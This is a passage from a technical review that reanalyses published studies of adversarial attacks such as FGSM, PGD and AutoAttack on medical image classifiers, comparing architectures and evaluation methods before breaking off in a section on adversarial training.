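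The published skin figures fit the second method. Suppose the 533 images were 135 malignant and 398 benign lesions, and the model labelled 82 of the malignant and 385 of the benign ones correctly. Accuracy is then 467/533, or 87.62%, and the average of sensitivity (60.74%) and specificity (96.73%) is 78.74%. If FGSM leaves 5 of the 82 and 135 of the 385 correct, accuracy on those 467 images is 29.98% and the average of sensitivity and specificity is 20.58%. Both accuracies and both averages match the published figures to the last digit.

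This reconstruction implies that accuracy under attack was calculated only on images the model had classified correctly before the attack. Over all 533 skin images, it would be 26.3% instead of 29.98%. For the retinal and two-class X-ray models at 1/255, the choice of images changes accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points. In the same reconstruction, FGSM lowered the skin model's sensitivity from 61% to 4% and its specificity from 97% to 34%, so the attacked model missed nearly every malignant lesion.

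If Ma and colleagues calculated the X-ray AUC in the same way, the model's sensitivity and specificity add up to 122.5%. Healthy X-rays probably made up most of the dataset, since adding mass as a class enlarged it by only 5%. Specificity must then lie between 94%, the overall accuracy, and 100%, which puts sensitivity between 22.5% and 28.5%. The model would have missed about three in four cases of pneumothorax before any attack, and most of the errors that FGSM added would have been false positives.

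The model's probabilities may have ranked the X-rays better than an AUC of 61.25% suggests. Finlayson and colleagues, whose data collection Ma and colleagues followed, reported a similar clean accuracy on chest X-rays but an AUC of 93.7%.

### Are medical models more fragile than others?

Ma and colleagues concluded that medical images are much easier to attack than everyday photographs. Repeated-step attacks with a perturbation budget of 1/255 or less fooled their medical models almost every time, whereas they wrote that attacks on photographs often need more than 8/255. *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks* restated the conclusion in 2022, and *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) still describes medical images as "significantly more vulnerable".

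Ma and colleagues compared two different kinds of attack. They ran untargeted attacks on models with two to four classes, but their figure for photographs comes from targeted attacks by Kurakin and colleagues, which had to make an ImageNet model output one particular label out of 1,000. That task is harder, which could explain a large part of the difference in budget. The X-ray results even suggest that an untargeted attack on a model with 1,000 classes should be relatively easy.

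Kurakin and colleagues' undefended network was still 40.7% accurate under untargeted FGSM at two grey levels. All of Ma and colleagues' medical models did worse at one grey level or less, which gives some support to the claim that medical models are easier to attack. But a single step was much weaker than repeated steps on Kurakin and colleagues' network, so some of the gap under FGSM may reflect how sharply the loss curves rather than how near the images are to a wrong label. The two groups also used different networks. A fairer test would fine-tune ResNet-50 on two kinds of everyday photograph and run the same untargeted attack at the same budgets.

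Ma and colleagues offered two reasons for the fragility they saw, the first being texture. They drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels where the loss gradient is largest, and in some medical images the marked regions were much bigger than in photographs. They suggested that rich biological texture makes the network respond to areas unrelated to the diagnosis, where small changes can then alter the output. They conceded that texture could be only part of the explanation, because some photographs have complex textures too.

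They considered the size of the networks more important. In a middle layer of ResNet-50, medical images produced simple patterns while photographs produced complex shapes, which suggested that the network was larger than the medical tasks needed. They then plotted the loss as they moved individual images up to 8/255 along two directions, one from the model's own gradient and one from the gradients of separately trained models. The loss rose steeply around the medical images but stayed fairly flat around the photographs. They attributed the steepness to using an overly complex network for a simple task.

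The plots do not establish that cause. Saying that the loss is steep is close to saying that the network is fragile. Steepness also depends on the scale of the network's scores. Tripling all the scores would leave every label and the perturbation needed to change it the same, but the loss would rise about three times as fast once the label was wrong. Training smaller networks on the same medical images and attacking them would test the explanation directly.

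### A comparison with the same architecture

An oncology imaging study removed one of these differences by using the same architecture, the 16-layer network VGG16, for medical and everyday images. The researchers trained it to recognise cancer in 2,600 lung nodules on CT, 1,696 breast lesions on mammograms and 4,000 brain lesions on MRI, and kept a third of each set for testing. As controls they trained it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They tried FGSM and two repeated-step attacks. With PGD at a budget of 0.004, accuracy changed as follows:

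- CT: from 75.4% to 25.6%
- mammography: from 76.4% to 23.9%
- MRI: from 93.6% to 6.4%
- CIFAR-10: from 86.1% to 71.9%
- MNIST: from 99.1% to 99.0%

PGD needed a perturbation budget above 0.01 to fool the CIFAR-10 model most of the time, and above 0.07 for the MNIST model. The researchers took this to confirm that medical models are more fragile.

The labels used in the attack probably explain why accuracy fell furthest on MRI among the scans. Before the attack, the models mislabelled 24.6% of CT images, 23.6% of mammograms and 6.4% of MRI images, and their accuracies after the attack were almost identical to these percentages. An attack that used predicted labels and flipped every prediction would produce this pattern, with a success rate close to 100% for all three kinds of scan.

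The gap between the scans and the controls is harder to dismiss, but image size may explain it. CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 pixels wide. If the scans had VGG16's usual width of 224 pixels, the growth in gradients with image size that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured would predict a sevenfold difference in sensitivity. The budgets needed for CIFAR-10 and the scans differ by only a factor of about 2.5. MNIST is also a weak control, because its digits are nearly pure black and white and stay easy to tell apart after a small change in brightness.

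Both studies show that undefended medical models can fail when an attack changes each pixel by about one grey level or less, but neither settles whether medical images are inherently more fragile.

The oncology researchers also retrained their networks on batches in which half the images were PGD images with the correct labels. Accuracy on attacked images rose by up to 42.9 percentage points for CT, 35.7 for mammography and 73.2 for MRI. The gain shrank as the test attack grew larger. When the perturbations used in training were too large, the network learned too little to do well even on clean images.

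The researchers also found that the images easiest to attack were the ones the models were most likely to get wrong without an attack. When they removed the 20% of test images whose labels changed under the smallest perturbations, the original models' clean accuracy on the remaining images was 5.9 points higher for CT, 3.7 for mammography and 5.2 for MRI. They suggested sending easily attacked images to a radiologist.

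### Newer results across several budgets

Some undefended models keep most of their accuracy. In *Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack*, Deem, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained variants of ResNet to tell apart three kinds of brain tumour on MRI, and set aside about 400 of their 4,023 images for attacks. Their most resistant model lost about 22% of its accuracy on full-sized scans under FGSM at ε = 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale, or nearly eight grey levels. The lowest white-box accuracy at that ε was about 63%, for a model trained on shrunken scans without augmentation (random flips and rotations of the training images). Ma and colleagues' X-ray model fell below 2% accuracy at an eighth of that ε or less.

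The milder result is partly due to the limits of the attack. Deem and colleagues also computed a 20-step PGD perturbation on a related network and applied it to that weakest model at the same budget. Accuracy fell to 60.35%, so the budget allowed more damaging perturbations than the one white-box FGSM produced. The attack's limits explain only a few percentage points of the difference from Ma and colleagues' result. The networks, training and task also differ, and the experiment does not show which of these made the brain models more robust.

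Their results also complicate the account based on image size. Models trained on 160 × 160 pixel scans were more fragile than models trained on 512 × 512 scans, the opposite of what Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found. Simon-Gabriel's group enlarged images by copying pixels, which adds inputs but no detail, whereas shrinking a scan removes detail that a network might need to identify the tumour.

Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, attacked a model observer, a program that replaces a person in checking whether faint objects are visible in a scan. Hospitals can use such a program to choose the lowest radiation dose that still gives usable images. This one used a U-Net, a network that compresses an image and then expands it again to locate objects. They trained it on 30,000 CT images of a plastic test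 object with cylindrical inserts 3 to 7 mm wide. Human observers had rated each image from 0 (no insert present) to 3 (insert certainly present) and marked the insert's position. The researchers split the images into five parts and trained five models, holding out a different part each time.

FGSM changed the predicted rating in up to about 75% of images at budgets between roughly 0.002 and 0.05 on the normalised scale. Detection of the insert was less vulnerable to the attack, which succeeded on about 25% of images at small budgets and 42% at moderate ones. Its success rate approached 100% only at ε = 1.

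These success rates do not measure loss of accuracy. Balli and colleagues used the model's own predictions as labels, so an attack could count as a success even if it moved a rating closer to the human one. A change from 3 to 2 also counted, although both ratings mean the observer thinks an insert is there.

They also tried the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches step by step for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. It succeeded in only 52% of cases for the rating and 55% for the position. The method has no fixed limit on perturbation size, so with full access to an undefended model it should nearly always succeed. The set-up may have hindered it, because the network produces one continuous score, which the researchers had to convert into four artificial class scores to run the attack.

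Adversarial training cut the Carlini–Wagner success rate for the rating to 7%, but this attack is a weak test of the defence because it failed on half the images even against the undefended model. The FGSM results are more informative, with success close to zero up to a budget of about 0.01 and then rising to about 60% at 0.1. The retrained model agreed with human observers on clean images about as well as the original did.

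Balli and colleagues compared 93 measures of brightness and texture in 723 pairs of images, before and after an FGSM attack with a budget of 0.001. Most barely changed. The main exception was cluster shade, which measures how lopsided the combinations of neighbouring grey levels are. It rose by about 35% in images where the attack changed the rating. This is consistent with the model relying on fine texture that people do not notice, but the correlation does not prove that the texture change made the attack succeed.

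### What ten test images can establish

*Practical Fast Gradient Sign Attack against Mammographic Image Classifier* (Yilmaz, 2020) describes what Yilmaz believed was the first attack on a mammogram classifier. He used 100 mammograms, 70 from healthy people and 30 from patients with cancer. He trained a small network with two convolutional layers on 90 of them, and it labelled 7 of the other 10 correctly.

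A program that called every mammogram normal would also score 70% on the full set, so the test result cannot show that the network had learned to recognise cancer. The 95% confidence interval for 7 correct out of 10 runs from about 40% to 89%, which is too wide to tell whether the model would do better than a coin toss on other mammograms.

The effect of the attack is just as uncertain. Apostolidis and Papakostas (2022), in *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis*, summarise it as accuracy that "decreased up to 30%". This could mean a fall of 30 percentage points or a fall to 30%, which on ten images differ by one mammogram. The label changes were real, because FGSM gives the same result every time on a fixed model. Yilmaz thus showed that a mammogram classifier can be fooled, but three or four changed labels are too few to estimate reliably how often.

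*Multiple instance learning based classification of diabetic retinopathy* (Matten, Scherer and colleagues, 2023) used a test set of 30 images of the retina's blood vessels, 22 from people with diabetes and 8 from healthy volunteers. FGSM with ε = 0.1 lowered the accuracy of a 14-layer ResNet from 0.733 to 0.528, after a correction for diabetic patients whose eyes showed no damage. A second model, which scored 100 small patches of each image and averaged the three highest scores, stayed at 0.9. The ResNet's drop amounts to about six images, but no whole number of correct answers out of 30 gives 0.528, so that score must be based on some other count.

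Larger samples narrow the range, but slowly. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* used 150 X-rays at each of 15 budgets, so an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

### Why the figures cannot be pooled

Averaging the results of these studies would combine different measures. Ma and colleagues' skin result shows how much these measures can differ for one attack on one model. Based on the counts reconstructed above, the model under attack correctly classifies 26% of all images, or 30% of those it classified correctly at first. The attack success rate is 70%, or 74% if every wrong label counts as a success, and accuracy falls by 61 percentage points.

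Counting every wrong label is especially misleading when the model was already inaccurate before the attack. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) tested seven networks on tissue slides, skin images, retinal images and chest X-rays at perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. The white-box success rate against their convolutional networks, averaged over seven attack methods, stayed between 93.1% and 94.1% across that range. They concluded that an attack's success depends little on perturbation size.

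Curl and colleagues used networks pretrained on ImageNet without fine-tuning them on the medical images, which probably explains the flat line. The networks had never learned the medical classes, so they would mislabel most tissue slides even without an attack, and the paper's definition of a successful attack includes those mistakes. A run at a budget of zero would show how much of the 93% comes from the attack. Ma and colleagues, whose models had learned their tasks, saw accuracy fall steeply as the budget grew.

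Second-hand summaries omit even more detail. Apostolidis and Papakostas list accuracy reductions of up to 90% and 63% for two networks that detect COVID-19 on X-rays and CT scans, 36% for a lung CT model and up to 75% for a skin cancer model. They don't give the perturbation budgets or say whether the reductions are relative or in percentage points. The "up to" figures are also the largest drops, which usually come from the largest perturbations. According to the same summary, structural similarity between the original and attacked mammograms in Yilmaz's experiment fell below 0.2 (identical images score 1), so some of the attacked images were visibly ruined.

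## Comparisons between model architectures

A hospital choosing between two undefended classifiers cannot use results from separate studies to tell which one loses less accuracy under FGSM. Someone has to train both networks and attack them under the same conditions.

A fair comparison needs the same images, perturbation limit and pixel scale, and models with similar accuracy on clean images. Otherwise a useless model can appear robust, since one that labels every X-ray as pneumonia gives the same answer before and after any attack. Each architecture also needs several training runs, because training is partly random and two copies of the same network can differ widely under attack even if they are equally accurate on clean images.

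### Five networks, ten training runs each

*On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* (Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) met most of these conditions. It tested the suggestion by Ma and colleagues that medical models are fragile because they are too complex for their tasks. The study compared five convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image to detect local patterns. The simplest, CBR-LargeT, had five convolutional layers. The others were ResNets with 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers.

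The researchers used 5,863 chest X-rays (pneumonia or normal), about 17,800 dermoscopy images (melanoma or not) and 84,495 optical coherence tomography (OCT) images, which are cross-sections of the retina made with light waves. The OCT images had four classes, three of them diseased. They shuffled and split each dataset ten times, trained every network from random weights on each split, and then attacked about 150 test images per class.

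The attack was FGSM targeted at the class with the lowest predicted probability. With two classes, this is the same as plain FGSM with the predicted label. With four classes, it pushes the image towards one of three wrong labels, which may not be the easiest to reach. The table gives the mean accuracy under attack and the standard deviation over the ten runs.

| Images and budget | CBR-LargeT | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
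| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-ray, ε = 1 | 88.8 ± 2.1% | 24.6 ± 11.1% | 15.1 ± 10.7% | 5.8 ± 3.3% | 9.4 ± 5.8% |
| Dermoscopy, ε = 0.1 | 92.8 ± 1.5% | 66.3 ± 12.4% | 49.4 ± 5.7% | 53.2 ± 13.1% | 49.1 ± 7.3% |
| OCT, ε = 2 | 88.6 ± 2.1% | 63.9 ± 6.6% | 63.0 ± 3.9% | 67.9 ± 3.9% | 68.7 ± 5.4% |

The paper does not state the pixel scale for its attack budgets. They are probably grey levels out of 255, since the paper gives its adversarial training budgets as fractions of 255. They cannot be on the 0-to-1 scale the researchers used to normalise their images, because ε = 1 would then let FGSM turn almost every pixel fully black or white, and no classifier would stay at 89%. If the budgets are grey levels, the dermoscopy attack changed each pixel by a tenth of a level, and saving the image as an 8-bit file would erase the change.

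CBR-LargeT's lead in robustness is far too large to be chance, and it came with little loss of accuracy on clean images. Its mean clean accuracy on X-rays was 96.4%, against 96.9% to 97.5% for the ResNets. Among the ResNets, ResNet-8 clearly beat ResNet-50 on X-rays and dermoscopy, by 15 and 17 percentage points, but on OCT the two deepest networks did slightly better than the two shallowest. Under a 20-step PGD attack with the same budget on OCT, ResNet-8 was ahead again, with 56% accuracy against 36% for ResNet-50.

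Comparing architectures requires repeated training because results vary between runs. If X-ray results are normally distributed around the means in the table, a researcher who trained ResNet-8 and ResNet-20 once each would find ResNet-20 more robust about 27% of the time.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested budgets from 0.01 to 10 but tabulated, for each kind of image, only the one with the widest gap between the best and worst networks. The gaps are smaller at other budgets. Each of the four ResNets also has the same mean clean accuracy on OCT as on dermoscopy (95.53%, 95.03%, 95.07% and 95.20%), although the standard deviations differ. This looks like a copying error, so it is uncertain whether the networks were equally accurate on OCT.

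### What counts as a small network

Rodriguez and colleagues call CBR-LargeT the least complex of the five, which is true if complexity means the number of layers. The number of weights gives a different order. A convolutional layer with k × k filters that turns a input channels into b output channels has k²ab weights, leaving out a few minor terms. CBR-LargeT comes from *Transfusion* (2019), a study of whether ImageNet pretraining helps on medical images, and uses 7 × 7 filters with 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 output channels. For a three-channel image that makes

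49 × (3·32 + 32·64 + 64·128 + 128·256 + 256·512) ≈ 8.5 million weights.

ResNet-50 has 23.5 million weights, according to *Performance Evaluation of Transfer Learning Based Medical Image Classification Techniques* (2025). But the usual ResNets with 8, 20 and 32 layers are very narrow, with fewer than half a million weights each. If Rodriguez and colleagues used that design, their most robust network had at least 18 times as many weights as each of three networks it beat.

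CBR-LargeT also has larger filters than the ResNets, shrinks the image after every layer, and lacks skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the next few layers unchanged. Any of these differences could affect how strongly the output reacts to small pixel changes.

The CBR models in *Transfusion* would allow a cleaner comparison. CBR-Small and CBR-LargeWide both have four layers of 7 × 7 filters, but CBR-Small has about 2.1 million weights and CBR-LargeWide has about 8.4 million, so a difference between them would be due to width. CBR-LargeWide and CBR-LargeT have nearly the same number of weights, but CBR-LargeT has five layers instead of four.

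Rodriguez and colleagues offer two explanations for their result. In saliency maps, CBR-LargeT responded mostly to the diseased region, while ResNet-50 responded to scattered areas unrelated to the diagnosis. They also reduced each network's last-layer output to two dimensions and drew a decision boundary there, and the images lay closer to the boundary for ResNet-50. The boundary plot is weak evidence because a separate nearest-neighbour classifier drew the boundary, and because the projection (t-SNE) keeps similar images together but distorts distances. The researchers acknowledge that the projection loses information.

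They recommend that medical teams without the expertise to defend their models choose the simplest one that performs adequately. The X-ray result supports choosing CBR-LargeT over a ResNet trained from scratch. It is weaker evidence about the models hospitals usually use, which start from ImageNet weights.

### Does capacity help or hurt?

Rodriguez and colleagues describe their finding as surprising because work on everyday images had linked robustness to capacity, the range of functions a network can represent. They mainly cite *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which made PGD the standard method for adversarial training. Much of that paper's argument concerns adversarial training, in which small networks failed to learn anything useful. But it also reports that larger networks withstood one-step attacks better even when they trained only on unaltered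 images, and that result is relevant to the medical comparison.

Other work on everyday images found no such steady rise. Kurakin and colleagues trained versions of their ImageNet network at between half and twice its normal size. Without adversarial training, a network of intermediate size was the most robust. They trained only one undefended network at each size, so chance could explain part of the pattern.

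*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports that widening a network's layers made its image gradients smaller and attacks that follow the gradient less successful, but left the network more vulnerable to the Carlini–Wagner attack. The paper concludes that capacity brings no real robustness. This suggests that a larger network can do better against FGSM without being harder to fool.

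The results on medical and everyday images conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments enlarged the models in different ways. The 2019 study made layers wider, whereas Rodriguez and colleagues made ResNets deeper and compared them with a shallow, fairly wide network of another type. Extra width may shrink the gradients while extra depth enlarges them. None of these studies varied width and depth separately on medical images, so the claim that medical models, unlike others, are better off small remains untested.

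### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and combines information from all the patches at once using a mechanism called attention. A convolutional network first combines information within small neighbourhoods of pixels, then across larger areas.

In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) compared a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet with a vision transformer (ViT) at identifying three subtypes of kidney cancer from microscope slides. The models were trained on slides from 897 patients in a public American collection and tested on slides from 249 patients from Aachen. On unattacked images, the ResNet-50 reached a mean AUC of 0.960 over five training runs, and the ViT reached 0.958.

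ViT also differed from ResNet-50 in number of weights and amount of pretraining data. As a control, the researchers added BiT, a convolutional network similar to ResNet-50 but with more weights and pretraining data. They then attacked the same 450 tiles (small squares cut from the slides). The table gives the percentage of tiles on which FGSM succeeded. The conversion to grey levels assumes a 0-to-1 pixel scale.

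| Budget ε | Grey levels | ResNet-50 | BiT | ViT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00025 | 0.06 | 13.3% | 16.4% | 2.2% |
| 0.00075 | 0.19 | 32.7% | 35.6% | 6.4% |
| 0.0015 | 0.38 | 46.0% | 46.0% | 12.9% |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 64.2% | 62.0% | 55.1% |

ViT was clearly more robust at the three small budgets. BiT did no better than ResNet-50, so ViT's advantage does not seem to come from more weights or more pretraining data. The attack's success rate against ViT at ε = 0.0015 was about the same as against ResNet-50 at 0.00025, so ViT tolerated about six times the budget. The claim in the paper's abstract that ViTs are "orders of magnitude more robust" is therefore too strong for FGSM.

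Repeated training runs support the ranking, though only for PGD. At ε = 0.0015, PGD lowered the mean AUC for whole slides to 0.429 for ResNet-50 and 0.827 for ViT (p = 0.01). At ε = 0.00025, the means were 0.919 and 0.944, and the difference was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.06).

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found that ViT's gradients were consistently smaller than ResNet-50's. This alone would make ViT more robust to FGSM at small budgets. Small gradients can also indicate gradient masking, but ViT was also more robust to the Square attack, which needs no gradients. At ε = 0.0015, that attack succeeded on 24.0% of tiles for ResNet-50 and 3.1% for ViT.

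The advantage largely disappears at 25 grey levels. The 55.1% for ViT probably doesn't mean that 45% of its correct labels survived, because the researchers counted any changed prediction as a success, and a tile that ViT had already mislabelled could stay wrong without changing. AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks, succeeded on 54.9% of tiles for ResNet-50, 58.0% for BiT and 55.8% for ViT at this budget. AutoAttack normally skips images that a model already gets wrong. If it did so here, these percentages are the shares of tiles that each model labelled correctly at first, and the attack fooled each model on all of those tiles.

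ViT did well only at budgets below half a grey level, and an 8-bit file would not preserve perturbations that small. All the models failed at the only larger budget. The experiment does not show how the networks compare between one and ten grey levels, where an attacker who alters saved images would probably work.

Kanca Gülsoy, Ayas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and enhancing the robustness of vision transformers against adversarial attacks*, attacked ViTs on public medical image collections and concluded that even minimal perturbations mislead them, and that adversarial training brings accuracy back above 80%. Despite the apparent contradiction, this conclusion and the pathology result can both hold for the same model, because Kanca Gülsoy, Ayas and colleagues assessed whether ViTs are safe in absolute terms, while Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues assessed whether they are safer than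 convolutional networks. In the pathology experiment, the attack's success rate against ViT rose almost sixfold between 0.06 and 0.38 grey levels, so a test that started at one or two levels could easily have found ViT fragile.

Differences in training and data could widen the disagreement further. Slide-level results in pathology average the predictions for 100 tiles, and a transformer with large-scale pretraining may behave differently from one trained mostly on a small medical collection. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues advised companies to build pathology products on ViTs, and large general-purpose pathology models now use them. However, *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* warns that attackers can exploit attention because it links every image patch to every other. FGSM does not specifically target those links, so a model could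 perform well under FGSM and still have this weakness.

### Models that combine images with text

Some newer classifiers use text as well as images. In *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems*, Mozhegova, Khattak and colleagues (2025) combined a large convolutional network with a language model to label chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. They used 3,999 cases from Indiana University, each with a frontal X-ray, a lateral X-ray and a written report, and kept 20% for testing.

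Three fusion methods combine the two models. Early fusion merges their internal features before a shared final layer. Late fusion trains a small layer to weigh their two predictions, and ensemble fusion adds the predictions. The table gives F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct. FGSM altered only the X-rays.

| Model | No attack | FGSM, ε = 0.03 | FGSM, ε = 0.2 |
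| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early fusion | 94.94 | 93.65 | 83.48 |
| Late fusion | 93.73 | 93.32 | 79.05 |
| Ensemble fusion | 91.88 | 84.45 | 48.00 |
| X-rays alone | – | 49.28 | 0.00 |

Mozhegova and colleagues conclude that combining images and text makes a model more robust. A simpler explanation is that a model could find the answer in the text and largely ignore the X-ray, because the reports contained the radiologist's findings and overall impression, in phrases such as "No acute pulmonary disease". A test that changed only the text supports this explanation. When the researchers replaced words with synonyms, early fusion's F1 score fell from 94.94 to 49.6, a much larger drop than under either FGSM attack.

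A classifier that needs the radiologist's conclusion is of little use for reading a new X-ray. About 64% of the cases were abnormal, so if "abnormal" is the positive class, a program that labelled every case abnormal would have an F1 score of about 78, close to the reported 79.05.

In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million image-caption pairs to give an image and its caption similar internal representations. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a short text description of each class. They adapted it through federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without exchanging patients' images. They simulated five hospitals, which trained the model on data from MedMNIST, a set of small, standardised medical image collections.

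All the models used the same image encoder, a vision transformer called ViT-B/32, so the study compares training methods rather than architectures. FedAvg averages all the hospitals' trained weights. FedProx also discourages each hospital's copy of the model from drifting away from the shared one. FedPer keeps the final classification layer local to each hospital, and FedBN does the same with certain normalisation layers. In the main experiment, the researchers froze the encoder and trained only the classification layer. In another, they fine-tuned the whole network. The table gives accuracy on CT images of organs, with no attack and under FGSM.

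| Training method | Frozen, no attack | Frozen, ε = 0.01 | Frozen, ε = 0.03 | Fully fine-tuned, ε = 0.01 | Fully fine-tuned, ε = 0.03 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | 90.1% | 66.3% | 56.3% | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| FedProx | 76.1% | 31.3% | 28.0% | 88.8% | 84.7% |
| FedBN | 72.9% | 20.2% | 16.0% | 95.5% | 92.3% |
| FedPer | 40.8% | 7.0% | 6.6% | 88.1% | 84.1% |

Full fine-tuning reversed the ranking. FedAvg went from best to worst, and FedBN's accuracy at the smaller budget rose from 20.2% to 95.5%, with the same encoder design, images and attack. FedAvg's training had most likely failed, although Fime and colleagues treat its collapse as a lack of robustness. The attack's success rate against FedAvg was only 10.8% at ε = 0.01. If that rate is the share of correctly classified images that the attack fooled, the remaining 5.1% accuracy implies that the model was right on fewer than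 6% of images before the attack.

Frozen FedAvg models did much worse on other types of images. At ε = 0.01, FGSM reduced accuracy from 84.7% to 28.5% on bowel tissue and from 59.0% to 5.8% on kidney cells. Accuracy on kidney cells rose to 16.1% at ε = 0.05, which suggests that the single step was overshooting.

The study's repeated-step attacks often look weaker than FGSM because of their settings. At the nominal budget of 0.01, they took ten steps of 0.0006, so they could move a pixel by at most 0.006 from its starting value. A fairer comparison uses the repeated attack without a random start at its next setting, where ten steps of 0.001 add up to 0.01. Under that attack, Frozen FedAvg's accuracy on the organ images was 62.8%, slightly below the 66.3% under FGSM at ε = 0.01.

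### What a ranking at one budget can tell a buyer

Model rankings depend on the images and the attack as well as the training method. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) compared four compact models on several MedMNIST collections. ZACH-ViT, a small transformer, had the best average rank under FGSM (2.00), and ABMIL, which pools information from image patches with learned weights, had the worst (3.00). Under PGD, ABMIL had the best average rank. ABMIL still came first under FGSM on blood cells and on chest X-rays with pneumonia, while ZACH-ViT came first on skin and OCT images. All four models lost much of their performance, so even the top-ranked model was not robust.

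A buyer can reject a model based on its accuracy at one perturbation size, for example if the exact version for sale drops from 97% to 9% when each pixel changes by one grey level. A model that stays at 89% in that test could still be less accurate than a rival when each pixel changes by three grey levels, or under an attack that takes more than one step.

The name of an architecture is a poor substitute for testing the delivered model under attack. A supplier that uses the pathology results to advertise a vision transformer would be relying on tests of a model with different weights, on cancer slides, with perturbations too small to survive in a saved file. The buyer would learn more from curves showing the delivered model's accuracy on local images at perturbation budgets from zero to at least a few whole grey levels. These curves need to be measured again if the supplier retrains the model,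 since ResNet-8's accuracy under attack on X-rays varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points.

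## Stronger attacks and defended models

A supplier that measures those curves with FGSM alone could overstate the model's robustness, because FGSM tests only one perturbation per image at each budget. Attacks that take repeated steps search more thoroughly within the same budget and often find errors that a single step misses.

### How projected gradient descent works

Projected gradient descent (PGD) usually starts from a random point within the budget around the original image. It then repeats three operations, typically between 10 and 100 times:

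1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
2. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Pull any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the allowed range (the projection).

In symbols, with Π standing for the projection:

x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇_x ℓ(x_t, y)))

If a pixel starts at grey level 120 and the budget is four levels, it must stay between 116 and 124. A step of one level from 123.5 would take it to 124.5, so the projection sets it to 124. If the gradient changes sign later, the pixel can move back down, which cannot happen in FGSM because it takes only one step.

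Ma and colleagues ran PGD for 20 steps of ε/10 each, enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. At ε = 1/255, their skin model was 29.98% accurate under FGSM and 0.43% accurate under PGD. By the counts reconstructed earlier, FGSM left 140 of 467 images correctly labelled and PGD left two, so PGD caused errors on at least 138 images where FGSM had failed to. The two-class X-ray model shows a similar gap at ε = 0.3/255, with 16.26% accuracy under FGSM and 0.56% under PGD.

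### Upper bounds and overshoot

Worst-case accuracy is the share of images that a model labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. An attack tests only some of those perturbations, so accuracy under any attack is at least as high as worst-case accuracy. For the skin model, FGSM puts worst-case accuracy at 29.98% at most, and PGD lowers that limit to 0.43%.

A made-up example shows how PGD avoids the overshoot described earlier. Suppose that moving all the pixels by u grey levels in the FGSM direction changes the right class's lead over the wrong class to

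m(u) = 0.1(u − 3)² − 0.3

The model classifies the original image correctly, with a lead of 0.6, but misclassifies it at u = 3, where the lead is −0.3. With a budget of eight levels, FGSM moves directly to u = 8, where the lead is 2.2 and the model is correct again, with more confidence than on the original image. PGD with steps of one level reaches a wrong label at u = 2 and settles at u = 3.

Dong and colleagues measured the same effect on a real model. They trained an 18-layer ResNet to grade diabetic retinopathy in four classes, using 960 of 1,200 retinal photographs, which leaves 240 for testing. The model was 50.0% accurate on clean images. The table gives its accuracy under attack, with budgets presumably on a 0-to-1 scale.

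| Budget ε | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/255 | 22.1% | 12.5% | 6.7% |
| 2/255 | 13.8% | 4.6% | 2.5% |
| 4/255 | 9.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | 20.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Under FGSM, the model classified 22 images correctly at 4/255 and 49 at 8/255. At least 27 images that it misclassified after the smaller step were therefore classified correctly after the larger one. Every image has a perturbation of at most 4/255 that makes the model misclassify it, but anyone who tested only with FGSM at 8/255 would conclude that the model keeps two-fifths of its accuracy.

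AutoAttack, which *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes as the standard benchmark for robustness, runs four attacks and counts an image as correct only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third searches for the nearest decision boundary. The fourth, the Square attack, tries changes to square patches at random places in the image, using only the model's output scores.

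PGD can also overestimate robustness. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested defended ImageNet classifiers on 1,000 photographs at 4/255. One classifier was 48.4% accurate under 100-step PGD but 42.4% under AutoAttack. Dong and colleagues' undefended two-class skin model was 12.8% accurate under PGD at 8/255 but 1.6% under AutoAttack.

PGD's settings also matter. On Dong and colleagues' two-class retinal model at 1/255, PGD reduced accuracy to 21.3%, while the Square attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 13.3%. Their PGD used steps of 1/255, as large as the whole budget, so it could only move each pixel between a few values. Smaller steps would probably have found more errors.

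FGSM remains attractive because it is fast. In Dong and colleagues' timings on retinal photographs, FGSM took 0.6 seconds, PGD 22.6 seconds and AutoAttack 738.6 seconds. Even AutoAttack's time is short compared with the time needed to train a model, so computing time is a weak reason to leave the stronger attacks out of a final test.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training replaces the ordinary training objective with a min-max problem:

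min_θ E[ max_δ ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], where no pixel of δ exceeds ε in size

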